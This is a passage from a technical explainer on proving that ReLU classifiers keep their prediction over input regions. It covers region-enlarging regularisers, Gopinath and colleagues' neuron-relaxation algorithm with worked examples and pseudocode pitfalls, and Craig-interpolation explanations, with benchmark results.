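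The programs also left out the inequalities that keep each neuron in its state. Including them would have shown whether the region contains any input on which the target class leads by the required margin, which Armenta mentions as a possible extension. The individual records of the 54 programs no longer exist, so nobody can recompute the count from stored data.

### Training for larger regions

Because training determines where the boundaries lie, it can also push them away from the data. Croce and colleagues found that the regions of normally trained networks were too small for meaningful guarantees, and they designed a regulariser to enlarge them. A regulariser is an extra penalty that training tries to reduce along with the classification error. Theirs is

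max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D).

Here d_B is the distance from a training input to the nearest neuron boundary, and d_D is the distance from that input to the nearest class boundary according to the frozen linear formula. d_D is negative if the network misclassifies the input. The constants γ_B and γ_D are target distances, and the penalty is zero once both distances reach their targets.

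In the four-neuron network, the input (1, −3) is d_B = 1.41 from the nearest neuron boundary and d_D = 2.83 from the class boundary. With both targets set to 2, the class boundary is far enough away to add no penalty, but the neuron boundary adds 1 − 1.41/2, or about 0.29. For (5, −6), the nearest neuron boundary is 0.71 away, so the penalty is about 0.65. Training would change the weights to move these boundaries farther from the inputs.

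Penalising only the nearest boundary would make training slow, since each update would move only one boundary. Croce and colleagues therefore average the penalty over several of the nearest boundaries and gradually reduce the number of boundaries during training.

Both parts of the penalty are necessary. If training moves only the class boundaries away from the input, the neuron boundaries stay close to it and still limit what can be proved. According to Croce and colleagues, adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered inputs, also often produces networks for which verifiers can't prove any useful limit on the error under attack. The penalty helps verifiers that use other methods too, because many of them work well only when most neurons keep their states under small changes to the input.

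In tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), German traffic signs and CIFAR-10, the method gave better proven limits on the error under attack than adversarial training did. On some datasets, the guarantee was exact for up to 99 percent of test inputs, because the class boundary was at least as close as any neuron boundary.

The reported accuracy was similar to or better than that of the best robust training methods of the time, but this comparison doesn't show how much the regulariser lowers accuracy relative to ordinary training. Croce and colleagues found that two other methods gave slightly larger guaranteed radii than the region did. They preferred the region's radius for training because it has a clear geometric meaning and training can maximise it directly.

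Lee and colleagues also trained networks to have large linear regions, so that the slope, and any explanation based on it, would stay the same around each input. This made training much slower, as described earlier.

### Boundaries that move late in training

Ordinary training can also move boundaries away from the data if it continues long enough. Humayun and co-authors found in 2024 that, long after a network's accuracy has levelled off, the number of neuron boundaries near its data points falls and the network becomes harder to attack. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) builds on this finding.

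The measure behind this finding uses a small set of points around an input, placed at equal distances on either side of it along several perpendicular directions. It counts the neurons that are on for some of these points and off for others. If the count is zero in a ReLU network, all the points and everything between them lie in one activation region. If the directions don't span the whole input space, a zero count doesn't show how far the region extends in the remaining directions.

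During training, the number of regions falls, rises, then falls again. Hanin and Rolnick's distances to the nearest region boundary match the first two stages, growing and then shrinking within 20 passes through the training data. Fahradyan and colleagues observed the second fall, which comes later, in fully connected networks with residual links, a ResNet-18, image transformers and small language models.

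Fahradyan and colleagues attribute the late change to massive activations, a few values inside the network that grow orders of magnitude larger than the rest. If one entry of a layer's input becomes huge and the other terms don't cancel its effect, the layer's pre-activations grow, and so do the distances to its neurons' boundaries. They prove this for a single layer. Their result for the whole network assumes that one entry also dominates the network's input, which isn't true of an ordinary image.

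Setting the largest activations to zero tests this explanation. In a small language model trained on Shakespeare, zeroing four of them raised the average count from 11.65 to 43.09, while zeroing four random activations left it almost unchanged at 11.62. Zeroing the large activations also reduced the share of predictions that survived an attack from 59.38 to 1.95 percent. Ordinary accuracy fell too, from 63.48 to 25.98 percent, so some of the lost robustness could come from general damage to the network.

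These results are not guarantees, because attacks can't prove robustness and the exact inequalities for activation regions don't apply to transformers, which contain operations that are not piecewise linear. The language model's average was 11.65 even before the researchers removed any activations, so boundaries still cut through typical neighbourhoods.

Larger distances also don't have to bring more images into each region, because a boundary can move away from two images and still pass between them. After He and colleagues trained their one-layer digit classifiers for 2,000 passes through the data, the wider ones still had almost one region per image.

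## Enlarging the region by freeing neurons

A full signature fixes the state of every hidden neuron, but the proof that the class stays the same often doesn't depend on all of them. Freeing a neuron removes its inequality, and the region grows unless that inequality was redundant. Gopinath and colleagues (2019) give an algorithm that finds neurons to free, calling a verifier at every step.

### The relaxation algorithm

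The algorithm starts from an input x₀ whose output meets the output condition.

1. Record the signature of x₀ and ask the verifier whether every input with that signature meets the output condition. If the verifier finds a counterexample, return the signature joined with the class inequalities and stop.
2. If the proof succeeds, free all the neurons in the last hidden layer and call the verifier again. As long as the proof succeeds, free one more layer at a time, moving towards the input.
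3. When freeing a layer makes the proof fail, that layer is the critical layer. Return all its neurons to the states they had on x₀.
4. Free the neurons of the critical layer one at a time, calling the verifier after each. If the proof still succeeds, leave the neuron free. Otherwise, fix it again.
5. Return the remaining pattern.

The result contains every neuron before the critical layer, at least one neuron in it, and none after it. In a fully connected network, such a pattern is closed, so the region is convex. The program deletes the inequalities of the free neurons. It doesn't have to recompute the rest, because each one depends only on earlier layers, whose states have not changed.

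### Two runs by hand

In the four-neuron network, the input (1, −3) turns u and p on and v and q off, and the network predicts class 1. The algorithm makes five calls:

| Call | Pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | u on, v off, p on, q off | Proved |
| 2 | u on, v off | Proved |
| 3 | No neuron fixed | Counterexample (0, 1): class 2 wins |
| 4 | v off | Counterexample (−2, 0): the scores tie |
| 5 | u on | Counterexample (4, 3): class 2 wins |

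The first hidden layer is critical, and the algorithm returns "u on, v off". The pattern is half as long as the signature, but its region is the same wedge as before, because the inequalities for p and q were redundant.

Call 4 fails only because the verifier counts ties as counterexamples. Otherwise the verifier would accept "v off", even though both classes score zero on the quarter of the plane where u and v are both off.

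The toy network with classes A and B gives a larger region. On (1, 4), N₁ and N₃ are off, N₂ and N₄ are on, and the network predicts class B.

| Call | Pattern | Region | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N₁ off, N₂ on, N₃ off, N₄ on | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 3 | Proved |
| 2 | N₁ off, N₂ on | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 2 | Proved |
| 3 | No neuron fixed | Whole plane | Counterexample (2, −1) |
| 4 | N₂ on | x₁ + x₂ > 2 | Counterexample (4, −1) |
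| 5 | N₁ off | x₁ ≤ x₂ | Proved |

The proof needs only the state of one neuron, N₁. When N₁ is off, N₃ receives no positive input, so class A scores 0 while class B scores at least 3. The guaranteed region grows to a half-plane, and the radius around (1, 4) rises from 1.41 to 2.12.

### The number of calls and minimality

Gopinath and colleagues state that the algorithm makes at most n + m calls, where n is the number of layers and m is the largest number of neurons in a layer. They count the input and output as layers, so n is 4 in both examples and the bound is 6. The exact maximum is one call for the signature, one for each hidden layer and one for each neuron in the critical layer. For an ACAS Xu network, which has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, the maximum is 57 calls. Testing every neuron separately would take about 300.

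Gopinath and colleagues use one query per rival class in *Prophecy*. At nine queries per call, a digit classifier with ten layers of ten neurons could need 21 calls, or 189 queries, for one starting image.

A single pass through the critical layer is enough. If the verifier finds a counterexample when the algorithm tries to free a neuron, that counterexample satisfies the pattern's requirements for all the other neurons. Later steps only remove requirements, so the counterexample would still satisfy those that remain, and trying to free the neuron again would fail.

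In a fully connected network, the resulting pattern is minimal, meaning that no smaller closed pattern inside it also guarantees the output condition. At least one neuron in the critical layer must stay fixed, because the proof failed when the whole layer was freed. Every earlier neuron feeds into that one, so a closed pattern has to include them all. In a convolutional network, the result may not be minimal, because some earlier neurons may feed only into neurons that are now free, and the algorithm never tests freeing them.

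The same paper also defines minimality more strictly, requiring that freeing any single fixed neuron breaks the guarantee. The algorithm doesn't always meet this definition. For the input (1, 0), where u, v and p are on and q is off, it frees only q and returns "u on, v on, p on". But "p on" alone guarantees class 1, and its region contains every input the network assigns to class 1. The algorithm can't find this pattern because it never frees an earlier neuron while a later one is fixed.

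Testing the neurons in the critical layer in any order gives a minimal pattern, but different orders can give different patterns, although Gopinath and colleagues write that the order doesn't matter because the conditions in a layer are independent. For example, a network could have two inputs between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons, r and s, with pre-activations x₁ and x₂. Class 1 has a constant score of 1.5, and class 2's score is the sum of the two neurons' outputs. Each neuron outputs at most 1, so class 2 can win only if both are on.

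At (−0.5, −0.5), both neurons are off. If the algorithm tests r first, it frees r and returns "s off", which covers the inputs with x₂ ≤ 0. If it tests s first, it returns "r off", which covers those with x₁ ≤ 0. The two regions have the same area, but one may contain far more real inputs than the other. An engineer can try several orders, each requiring at most m extra calls, and keep the pattern with the highest support. Finding the pattern with the fewest neurons could require checking exponentially many patterns in the size of the network, so the paper's algorithm finds a minimal one instead.

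### Pitfalls in the published pseudocode

The pseudocode stores the verifier's result in a variable named "sat", short for satisfiable. "Sat" means that the verifier found a counterexample, so the proof failed, and "unsat" means that the proof succeeded. A programmer who reads "sat" as "the condition is satisfied" would keep exactly the patterns that have counterexamples. Dingliwal and colleagues use the opposite convention, in which a function called checkSAT is true when the verifier returns "unsat".

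The loop over layers runs while the layer number is greater than 1. This works if the input counts as layer 1, as in the paper's definition of a network. In the paper's worked example, however, layer 1 is the first hidden layer, so the loop ends before testing the example's critical layer, and the procedure returns nothing. The loop should run until it has tested the first hidden layer.

The printed procedure also has no return statement for the case where the proof succeeds with every neuron free. In that case the output condition holds for all permitted inputs, so it should return an empty pattern.

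Timeouts are missing too. A program should treat a timeout as a failed proof and keep the neuron fixed, as *Prophecy* does when it checks a rule. The guarantee still holds, but the pattern may include neurons that a faster verifier could have freed.

### Why free neurons make verification hard

With every neuron fixed, verification reduces to a few linear programs. A free neuron can be on or off, so k free neurons give up to 2ᵏ combinations of states, each with its own linear formula. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

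Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that shows why verification is hard. It encodes logical formulas as ReLU networks with one hidden layer, so that a counterexample exists exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. A verifier that could quickly check every such network could also quickly solve logical satisfiability, a standard hard problem.

Many free neurons cause no difficulty because the rest of the pattern already determines their states, as it does for p and q in the wedge. The difficulty comes from neurons that can still take either state. The contest's Relusplitter benchmark rewrites a network so that more neurons can switch but the function stays the same, which makes the same property harder to prove.

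Reluplex, the verifier that Gopinath and colleagues used in 2019, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It searches for a counterexample by gradually satisfying the ReLU relations. It splits on a neuron only when this isn't enough, assuming that the neuron is on or off and backtracking if the assumption leads to a contradiction. Katz and colleagues found that the search could ignore many of the ReLUs. Earlier specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons, or were limited to input regions where no neuron changes state.

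Proofs were still slow. Gopinath and colleagues report that Reluplex took 31 minutes on one safety property of an ACAS Xu network and about five hours on another, and timed out after 12 hours on a third.

Newer verifiers have replaced Reluplex. Dingliwal and colleagues and the *Prophecy* tool use Marabou, which did not compete in the 2026 contest. α,β-CROWN came first, followed by Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best methods combine bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics cards. Bound propagation computes limits on each neuron's value over the whole input set. If the limits show that no other class can score highest, the proof is complete. Otherwise, branch and bound splits the problem, for instance by treating a neuron's on and off states separately, and computes tighter limits for each part.

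The contest allows 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu property, although some of the original proofs took days or never finished. At that limit, 57 calls would take up to 1.8 hours for one starting input. Larger networks take longer. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per task, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 robustness checks on six image classifiers. It timed out on 14 percent of the checks for the worst network, even though all six were trained with the aim of making them provably robust.

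A verifier also has to accept the pattern as a constraint. Gopinath and colleagues modified Reluplex to restrict hidden neurons, and *Prophecy* sets limits on the hidden values through Marabou's programming interface. A closed pattern can instead be written as inequalities on the input, but the contest's original file format could not express general linear constraints. The 2026 version of the format is meant to remove this limitation.

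### Results on a digit classifier

Gopinath and colleagues applied the algorithm to their 100-neuron digit classifier and listed 22 patterns in a table. The table groups the patterns by the last layer in which each one fixes any neurons. This is the critical layer if the first check succeeded.

| Last layer with fixed neurons | Number of patterns | Support of each pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2, 4, 217, 358, 748, 758, 1,338, 1,928, 2,010, 3,904 |
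| 3 | 4 | 10, 19, 52, 97 |
| 4 | 3 | 2, 12, 236 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 1, 3 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |

The best pattern fixes the first layer and one neuron in the second, leaving 89 of the 100 neurons free. The network is guaranteed to classify every matching input as a 6. The pattern covers 3,904 training images, or roughly two-thirds of the 6s, since the training set has about 6,000 images per digit.

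Most of the other patterns cover far less. Ten of the 22 have a support of 12 or lower, and none guarantees the digit 7. Even if no two patterns overlap, together they cover less than a fifth of the 60,000 training images.

Freeing many neurons doesn't ensure high support. One pattern for the digit 2 also fixes just 11 neurons, but only four images follow it.

The pattern with all 100 neurons fixed is ambiguous because the algorithm returns the full signature both when it can't free any neuron and when the first check fails. In the second case, the guarantee also requires the class inequalities, which the table doesn't show.

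These results depend on the narrow first layer. All 22 patterns fix its ten neurons, which have so few combinations of states that thousands of images can share one. In a wider network, the first layer alone can give nearly every image a different combination, so the algorithm would have to free neurons in that layer to gain much support. It frees them only if the proof succeeds with every later layer free.

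### When the first check fails

The algorithm frees no neurons when a class boundary cuts through the starting region, which happened in 53 of the 127 starts that Dingliwal and colleagues tried. They see no general reason for a signature to match a class, because the output condition doesn't take the network's structure into account.

Their solution is to have the verifier prove a substitute condition that always holds at the start. Let L(x) be the linear formula for class c's lead over its rival in the activation region of x₀. Inside that region, the real lead equals L(x). The substitute condition allows an error of up to ε, a positive tolerance:

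real lead > L(x) − ε.

The full signature implies the substitute condition for any ε, so the first check can't fail. The algorithm then frees neurons as before while the verifier can still prove the condition. Finally, it adds the inequality L(x) ≥ ε to the remaining pattern. In the resulting region, the real lead is greater than L(x) − ε, which is at least zero, so the network predicts class c.

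Dingliwal and colleagues expect many neurons to have little effect on the scores, so that a small tolerance is enough to free them. But a larger tolerance also makes the final inequality stricter. A small network shows both effects. Its inputs lie between 0 and 4, and its scores are

- class 1: ReLU(x₁)
- class 2: ReLU(x₂) + 0.1·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 4).

At (2, 1), the third neuron is off and class 1 leads by 1. The linear formula is L(x) = x₁ − x₂. The first check fails, so the original algorithm returns the region where x₁ > x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4, which has an area of 4. The third neuron can change the lead by at most 0.4, so any tolerance above 0.4 frees it.

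| Tolerance ε | Third neuron | Guaranteed region | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Fixed | x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.1 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | Free | x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.5 | 6.1 |
| 1 | Free | x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | Free | x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1.5 | 3.1 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the method frees no useful neuron, and the region loses a strip along the class boundary. With a tolerance of 1.5, the region no longer contains the starting input, because that input's lead is only 1.

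Dingliwal and colleagues therefore set ε to a fraction of the lead at x₀. They tested the method on a diabetes classifier with nine inputs and hidden layers of 12 and 10 neurons, trained on a dataset of 768 records. The training inputs produced 127 different signatures, and they ran the method once from each. As the fraction increased, the average support and the average volume of the largest box inside the region both rose, peaked when ε was half the lead at x₀, and then fell.

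At that setting, the support was higher than with the original algorithm in 50 cases and equal in 41, so it must have been lower in the other 36. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 50 to 36 would occur by chance about one time in six. This is weak evidence from a small student project that tested one small network and chose the setting on the same 127 starts.

They also tested two images on a digit classifier with ten layers of ten neurons, and said they stopped there because the verifier calls took too much computation. For one image, the support rose from 343 to 397.

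Every region that either method returns comes with a proof, so a program can run the original algorithm, try several tolerances, and keep whichever region has the highest support. An engineer then doesn't have to choose a method in advance, and the only drawback is that the program makes more verifier calls.

The substitute condition relates the output to the input, and not every verifier accepts such conditions. A similar condition appears in the contest benchmark LinearizeNN, where verifiers check whether the output of a controller for taxiing aircraft stays within a margin of a linear formula. To work around limits in the contest's file format, the benchmark adds a connection that carries the inputs directly to the output layer.

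The substitute condition is also stricter than the guarantee requires. It limits the formula's error everywhere in the pattern, even where class c leads by so much that a large error wouldn't break the guarantee. The verifier could instead check the final claim directly, by looking for an input that follows the pattern and satisfies L(x) ≥ ε but on which class c doesn't win. Every pattern that passes the tolerance test also passes this direct test, as do some patterns that fail the tolerance test.

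## Enlarging the region by logical interpolation

Freeing neurons one by one requires a new verifier call for each attempt. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) instead derives a region from a single proof. The method starts from the smallest guaranteed region, the sample input alone. A solver proves that the network can't give this input any other class. The method then extracts from the proof a weaker condition on the input that still rules out every other class.

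### From a contradiction to a condition on the input

The method encodes the problem as two formulas:

- **A:** the input equals the sample.
- **B:** the input is within its permitted limits, the network computes its scores from that input, and a class other than c wins.

A and B contradict each other, because the network gives the sample class c. A Craig interpolant, as Rümmer (2026), in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*, defines it, is a formula I with three properties:

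1. A implies I.
2. I and B contradict each other.
3. I uses only variables that occur in both A and B.

The first property puts the sample in the region that I describes. The second guarantees that every permitted input in the region gets the same class as the sample. The third makes I a condition on the input alone, because A doesn't mention any neurons. But A is itself an interpolant, so the definition allows a region of only one point. The region's size depends on the proof and on how the solver extracts I from it.

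For linear inequalities, the extraction uses Farkas' lemma. If a list of them has no solution, we can multiply each inequality by a suitable non-negative number and add the results to get a false statement, such as −3 ≥ 0. The multipliers therefore prove that there is no solution. Rümmer shows that adding up only A's inequalities, with the same multipliers, gives an interpolant.

### A worked case with Farkas multipliers

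Labbaf and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with three inputs between 0 and 4 and two hidden neurons. Call the neurons g and h, and use the same letters for their outputs. The pre-activations are

- g: 2x₁ + x₃
- h: x₂ − x₁ − x₃

and the scores are g − 4h for class 1 and 4h − g for class 2. Class 1 wins ties. On the sample (1, 1, 3), g outputs 5 and h is off with pre-activation −3, so class 1 wins by 5 to −5.

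The inputs are never negative, so g always outputs 2x₁ + x₃. Class 2 wins only if 4h is greater than that. The solver considers the two states of h separately:

- If h is off, class 2 needs 2x₁ + x₃ < 0, which the input limits rule out. The proof uses nothing from A, so the interpolant for this case is "true".
- If h is on, B contains x₂ − x₁ − x₃ > 0. The sample gives x₁ ≥ 1, x₃ ≥ 3 and x₂ ≤ 1. With every multiplier equal to 1, the sum is

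(x₁ − 1) + (x₃ − 3) + (1 − x₂) + (x₂ − x₁ − x₃) = −3.

None of the four brackets can be negative, yet they add up to −3. The first three come from A and together give the interpolant x₁ + x₃ − x₂ ≥ 3. When B consists of alternative cases, Rümmer's rule joins their interpolants with "and", so this inequality is also the final result.

A different proof gives a different region. When h is on, class 2 also requires 4x₂ − 6x₁ − 5x₃ > 0. A proof that uses this inequality multiplies the sample's inequalities by 6, 5 and 4, which gives the region 6x₁ + 5x₃ − 4x₂ ≥ 17. A third proof uses the input limit x₂ ≤ 4 in place of the sample's x₂ ≤ 1 and gives x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4. *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, by Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, uses this last region as its example.

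The same proof also has a dual interpolant, which comes from adding B's inequalities and negating the result. In the first proof, B's inequalities sum to x₂ − x₁ − x₃ > 0, and the negation is x₁ + x₃ − x₂ ≥ 0. The table gives both interpolants for each proof and the share of the permitted cube that each covers.

| Inequalities used from B | Interpolant from A's sum | Share | Dual interpolant | Share |
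|---|---|---|---|---|
| h is on | x₁ + x₃ − x₂ ≥ 3 | 32% | x₁ + x₃ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 83% |
| Class 2 wins | 6x₁ + 5x₃ − 4x₂ ≥ 17 | 39% | 6x₁ + 5x₃ − 4x₂ ≥ 0 | 91% |
| h is on, x₂ ≤ 4 | x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4 | 50% | x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4 | 50% |

The region that covers 91 percent contains every input the network assigns to class 1. It includes inputs such as (1, 2, 0.5), where h is on, so interpolation can extend a guarantee beyond the sample's activation region.

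An interpolant from A's sum gives a robustness radius of zero unless it is "true". All of A's inequalities hold with equality at the sample, so their sum does too, and the sample lies on the edge of the region. For example, the condition x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4 covers half the cube, but lowering x₁ from 1 to 0.99 violates it. The dual interpolants in the first two rows leave room around the sample in every direction.

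### The 2025 study

Labbaf and colleagues used OpenSMT, a general-purpose solver for formulas that combine logic and arithmetic. They tested three networks:

| Task | Inputs | Classes | Neurons in each hidden layer | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-attack risk | 13 | 2 | 50 | 303 |
| Obesity level | 15 | 7 | 10, 20, 10 | 50 |
| MNIST digits | 784 | 10 | 200 | 50 |

They compared five interpolation algorithms, which they named by logical strength. A stronger condition covers fewer inputs. "Strong" uses A's Farkas sum, "weak" is its dual, and "mid" lies between them. "Stronger" splits the Farkas sum into several conditions, and "weaker" is the dual of "stronger".

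| Algorithm | Average terms: heart attack | Obesity | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 20.1 | 29.0 | 927.3 |
| Strong | 51.0 | 45.8 | 209.0 |
| Mid | 51.0 | 45.8 | 209.0 |
| Weak | 51.0 | 46.1 | 209.0 |
| Weaker | 198.2 | 64.1 | 67,330.6 |

A term is one equation or inequality. The algorithms took similar amounts of time, averaging about 0.04 seconds per sample for heart attacks, 0.3 to 0.4 seconds for obesity and 9 to 11 seconds for digits. The "stronger" algorithm relaxed no inputs, so every input stayed fixed at its sample value. "Mid", "weak" and "weaker" relaxed all of them. The number of relaxed inputs indicates little about the region's size, however, since x₁ + x₃ − x₂ ≥ 3 also relaxes all three of its inputs.

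In the three middle rows, the measured averages are close to the number of hidden neurons plus the number of rival classes. This sum is 51 for the heart-attack network (50 neurons and one rival class), 209 for the digit network (200 and nine), and 46 for the obesity network (40 and six). This is probably because the solver's proof first establishes each neuron's state at the sample and then rules out each rival class. If so, the resulting formula would have the same structure as the list of inequalities from the activation signature and the output condition, perhaps with different thresholds.

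On the heart-attack network, Labbaf and colleagues compared the "weak" algorithm with two older kinds of explanation: abductive explanations, which keep some inputs at their sample values and let the others vary freely, and interval explanations, which are boxes that give each input its own range.

| Explanation | Inputs relaxed | Terms | Solver calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 s |
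| Interval | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 s |
| Interpolation | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 s |

The older methods test one input at a time, so the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of inputs, as Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) note in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*. An image of 784 pixels would need hundreds of queries, while interpolation needs one. The timing of the interval method is less certain than the number of queries, because the published method worked only on decision trees and Labbaf and colleagues had to write their own version.

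Interpolation was faster, but when Labbaf and colleagues compared its regions with the boxes in pairs, they consistently found that the two overlapped and neither contained the other, so neither method is better for every purpose. The interval method relaxes inputs in a fixed order and so extends furthest along the first ones, while interpolation spreads the expansion more evenly. An engineer who already has a box can use it as formula A in place of the sample, which gives a strictly larger region. This took 2.53 seconds on the heart-attack network.

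When Labbaf and colleagues enlarged the digit images from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels, the running time of interpolation stayed fairly stable, while that of VeriX, a tool that makes one verifier query per pixel, rose steeply. When they increased the network's depth from one to four hidden layers, interpolation's running time grew faster than VeriX's. They suspect this is because OpenSMT treats the network as an ordinary formula and has no methods specific to neural networks.

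### Fixing and guiding neurons

Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, address the problem of depth by giving the solver the activation signature. In the 2025 encoding, the solver may have to try both branches of every ReLU, on and off. The newer method can treat a neuron in two ways:

- **Fixing** deletes the branch that the sample doesn't take.
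- **Guiding** keeps both branches but makes the solver try the sample's branch first when it has to guess. The solver works through the neurons from the first layer to the last.

Guiding changes only the order of the search, so it can't make a proof wrong. Fixing neurons can, because the solver then proves something about a different network. In the three-input example, fixing both neurons makes h always zero. The resulting network assigns class 1 to every permitted input, so "true" is a valid interpolant for it. But the real network assigns (0, 4, 0) to class 2, by a score of 16 to −16.

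To keep the guarantee sound, the method adds one condition for each fixed neuron, requiring it to stay in its state at the sample. The final region is

(interpolant for the restricted network) and (conditions for the fixed neurons).

For any input that meets the second part, the fixed neurons have the same outputs in both networks, so the scores are also the same. If the input also meets the first part, the restricted network assigns it class c, so the real one does too. The sample meets both parts, so the region isn't empty. In the example, the second part is 2x₁ + x₃ > 0 and x₂ − x₁ − x₃ ≤ 0, which correctly excludes (0, 4, 0).

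The printed proof has a small error. It treats the real network's formula, joined with the neuron conditions, as equivalent to the restricted network's formula alone. At (0, 4, 0), however, the restricted formula can be satisfied but the neuron conditions can't. Joining the conditions to the restricted formula as well makes the two sides equivalent, and the theorem is unaffected.

A neuron whose pre-activation at the sample is close to zero would put a boundary right next to the sample. Kolárik and colleagues suggest leaving such neurons free, for instance those with a pre-activation within 0.001 of zero.

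### Choosing which neurons to fix

The experiments compare four settings:

| Setting | Fixed neurons | Guided neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Direct (the 2025 method) | None | None |
| Guide-all | None | All |
| Fix-all | All | None |
| Hybrid | Those with the same state at the sample and at a nearby input of another class | All |

For Hybrid, the program first runs projected gradient descent, a standard attack. Starting near the sample, the attack repeatedly changes the input in the direction that most reduces the network's confidence in class c, while staying within a small distance of the sample. If it finds an input with another class, the program compares that input's signature with the sample's and frees only the neurons whose states differ. Because these neurons change state between the sample and an input of another class, they are likely to affect the shape of the boundary.

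In the three-input network, the input (0.5, 3, 1) belongs to class 2 and turns on both g and h, while the sample turns on only g. Hybrid would therefore fix g and free h. This is enough to obtain the region covering 91 percent of the cube, if the solver finds the right proof and uses the dual interpolant.

Hybrid uses one attack to choose the neurons, whereas the relaxation algorithm tests each choice with a verifier. A poor choice can shrink the region but can't make the guarantee false. Hybrid may also free a neuron in an early layer while fixing a later neuron that receives its output. The pattern is then not closed, so the region may not be convex.

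### Depth and running time

Kolárik and colleagues tested 100 samples from each of five datasets: the three from 2025 plus CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The last two have 3,072 inputs each. The networks had 50 neurons per hidden layer, with up to 14 layers for images and up to eight for medical data. The time limit per explanation was 15 minutes for traffic signs, ten for digits and CIFAR-10, and five for medical data.

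Direct never finished on networks with more than four layers. The other settings reached much greater depths:

- Guide-all was much faster than Direct, even though it encodes the same complete network.
- Fix-all was the fastest setting on the medical data and traffic signs, but it timed out on deeper networks for digits and CIFAR-10. Kolárik and colleagues blame OpenSMT's linear arithmetic, which struggled with so many constraints.
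- Hybrid avoided most of these timeouts and was usually the fastest or second fastest.

VeriX slightly outperformed all four settings on the heart-attack data, which has only 13 inputs, but was much slower on images. With 200 neurons per layer, more of the methods timed out, though Fix-all still scaled well on traffic signs.

### Why fixing every neuron didn't shrink the regions

Kolárik and colleagues compared the methods on heart-attack networks with one to four layers, using the "strong" algorithm. Every Guide-all region and 98 percent of the Hybrid regions lay inside the corresponding Fix-all region, even though fixing neurons adds conditions, which one would expect to shrink the regions. Direct and Guide-all gave equivalent regions in 98 percent of cases.

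Their two reasons are that the activation region is still large enough to leave room for generalization and that its convex constraints make it easier for the interpolation algorithm to generalize. The three-input network behaves the same way. Fix-all can return the whole activation region, which covers 83 percent of the cube, while the interpolants from A's sum cover 32 to 50 percent and all lie inside that region.

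But a Fix-all region can't be larger than the region defined by the full signature and the class inequalities, which a program can write down without a solver. This is because Fix-all's conditions confine the region to the sample's activation region, and its interpolant must rule out every rival class there. Every Guide-all region in the test lay inside a Fix-all region, so leaving the neurons free never extended a region beyond the activation region.

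The comparison is therefore better evidence about the "strong" algorithm than about the value of free neurons. With the weaker algorithms, the interpolated region and the Fix-all region often overlapped without either containing the other, so some interpolated regions extended beyond the Fix-all region. In the three-input network, only a dual interpolant with h free reaches 91 percent.

The first reason is also less convincing for image classifiers, because nearly every real image is the only one in its activation region. A Fix-all region can allow large changes to the pixels of one digit, as in the paper's MNIST examples, and still contain no other image from the dataset.

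### Large formulas

The explanations are much longer than those of the older methods. VeriX's take up a few kilobytes, while those of Kolárik and colleagues can reach tens or hundreds of megabytes. Much of this length is unavoidable when the method fixes every neuron. A traffic-sign network with 14 layers of 50 neurons gives 700 conditions with 3,072 coefficients each, or about 2.2 million coefficients. Written as exact fractions of 20 characters, these would fill 43 megabytes.

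Labbaf and colleagues found even the 2025 formulas too complicated to read, although most were far smaller. One remedy is to delete conditions that aren't needed for the contradiction with B, which can also enlarge the region. For the heart-attack network, this cut the "strong" formulas from an average of 51 terms to 3.8 but increased the time from 0.04 to 16.77 seconds. On the obesity and digit networks, this exhaustive deletion exceeded the two-hour limit for each dataset.

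Another option is to vary only two inputs and keep the rest at their sample values, which gives a two-dimensional slice that an engineer can plot. One plot for the heart-attack network shows a high predicted risk as age rises and blood pressure falls. The slice's guarantee holds only for people whose other 11 values equal those of the sample.

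## Grouping unlike inputs by patterns at inner layers

The guaranteed regions so far all start from a single input, but a layer pattern can cover inputs from many parts of the input space. Because it fixes the activation states of neurons in only one hidden layer, two images of a handwritten 2 can differ in most of their pixels and still follow the same pattern. The set of inputs that follow a pattern can be much larger than the earlier regions, but it usually isn't a single polytope, and proving that all of it has one class requires a general verifier.

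### One convex set at the layer, many pieces at the input

In the space of its layer's pre-activations, a layer pattern is a convex set with flat sides, because it only restricts the signs of some of them. In the input space, it is a union of convex pieces. Gopinath and colleagues state this as Proposition 2 of their 2019 paper. Let σ be a layer pattern that guarantees the output condition, and let σ₁, σ₂ and so on be all the ways of fixing every neuron that feeds into σ's neurons, directly or through other layers. Then:

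- **(A)** Each combined pattern "σ and σᵢ" is an input property.
- **(B)** An input follows σ exactly when it follows one of the combined patterns.

Part (A) holds because each combined pattern is closed, which makes its region convex, and because every input that follows the pattern also follows σ. Part (B) holds because any input puts the feeding neurons in exactly one combination of states, so the pieces never overlap, although some may be empty.

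In the four-neuron network, "p on, q off" guarantees class 1, whose score is p − q. Two neurons, u and v, feed into p and q, so there are four possible pieces:

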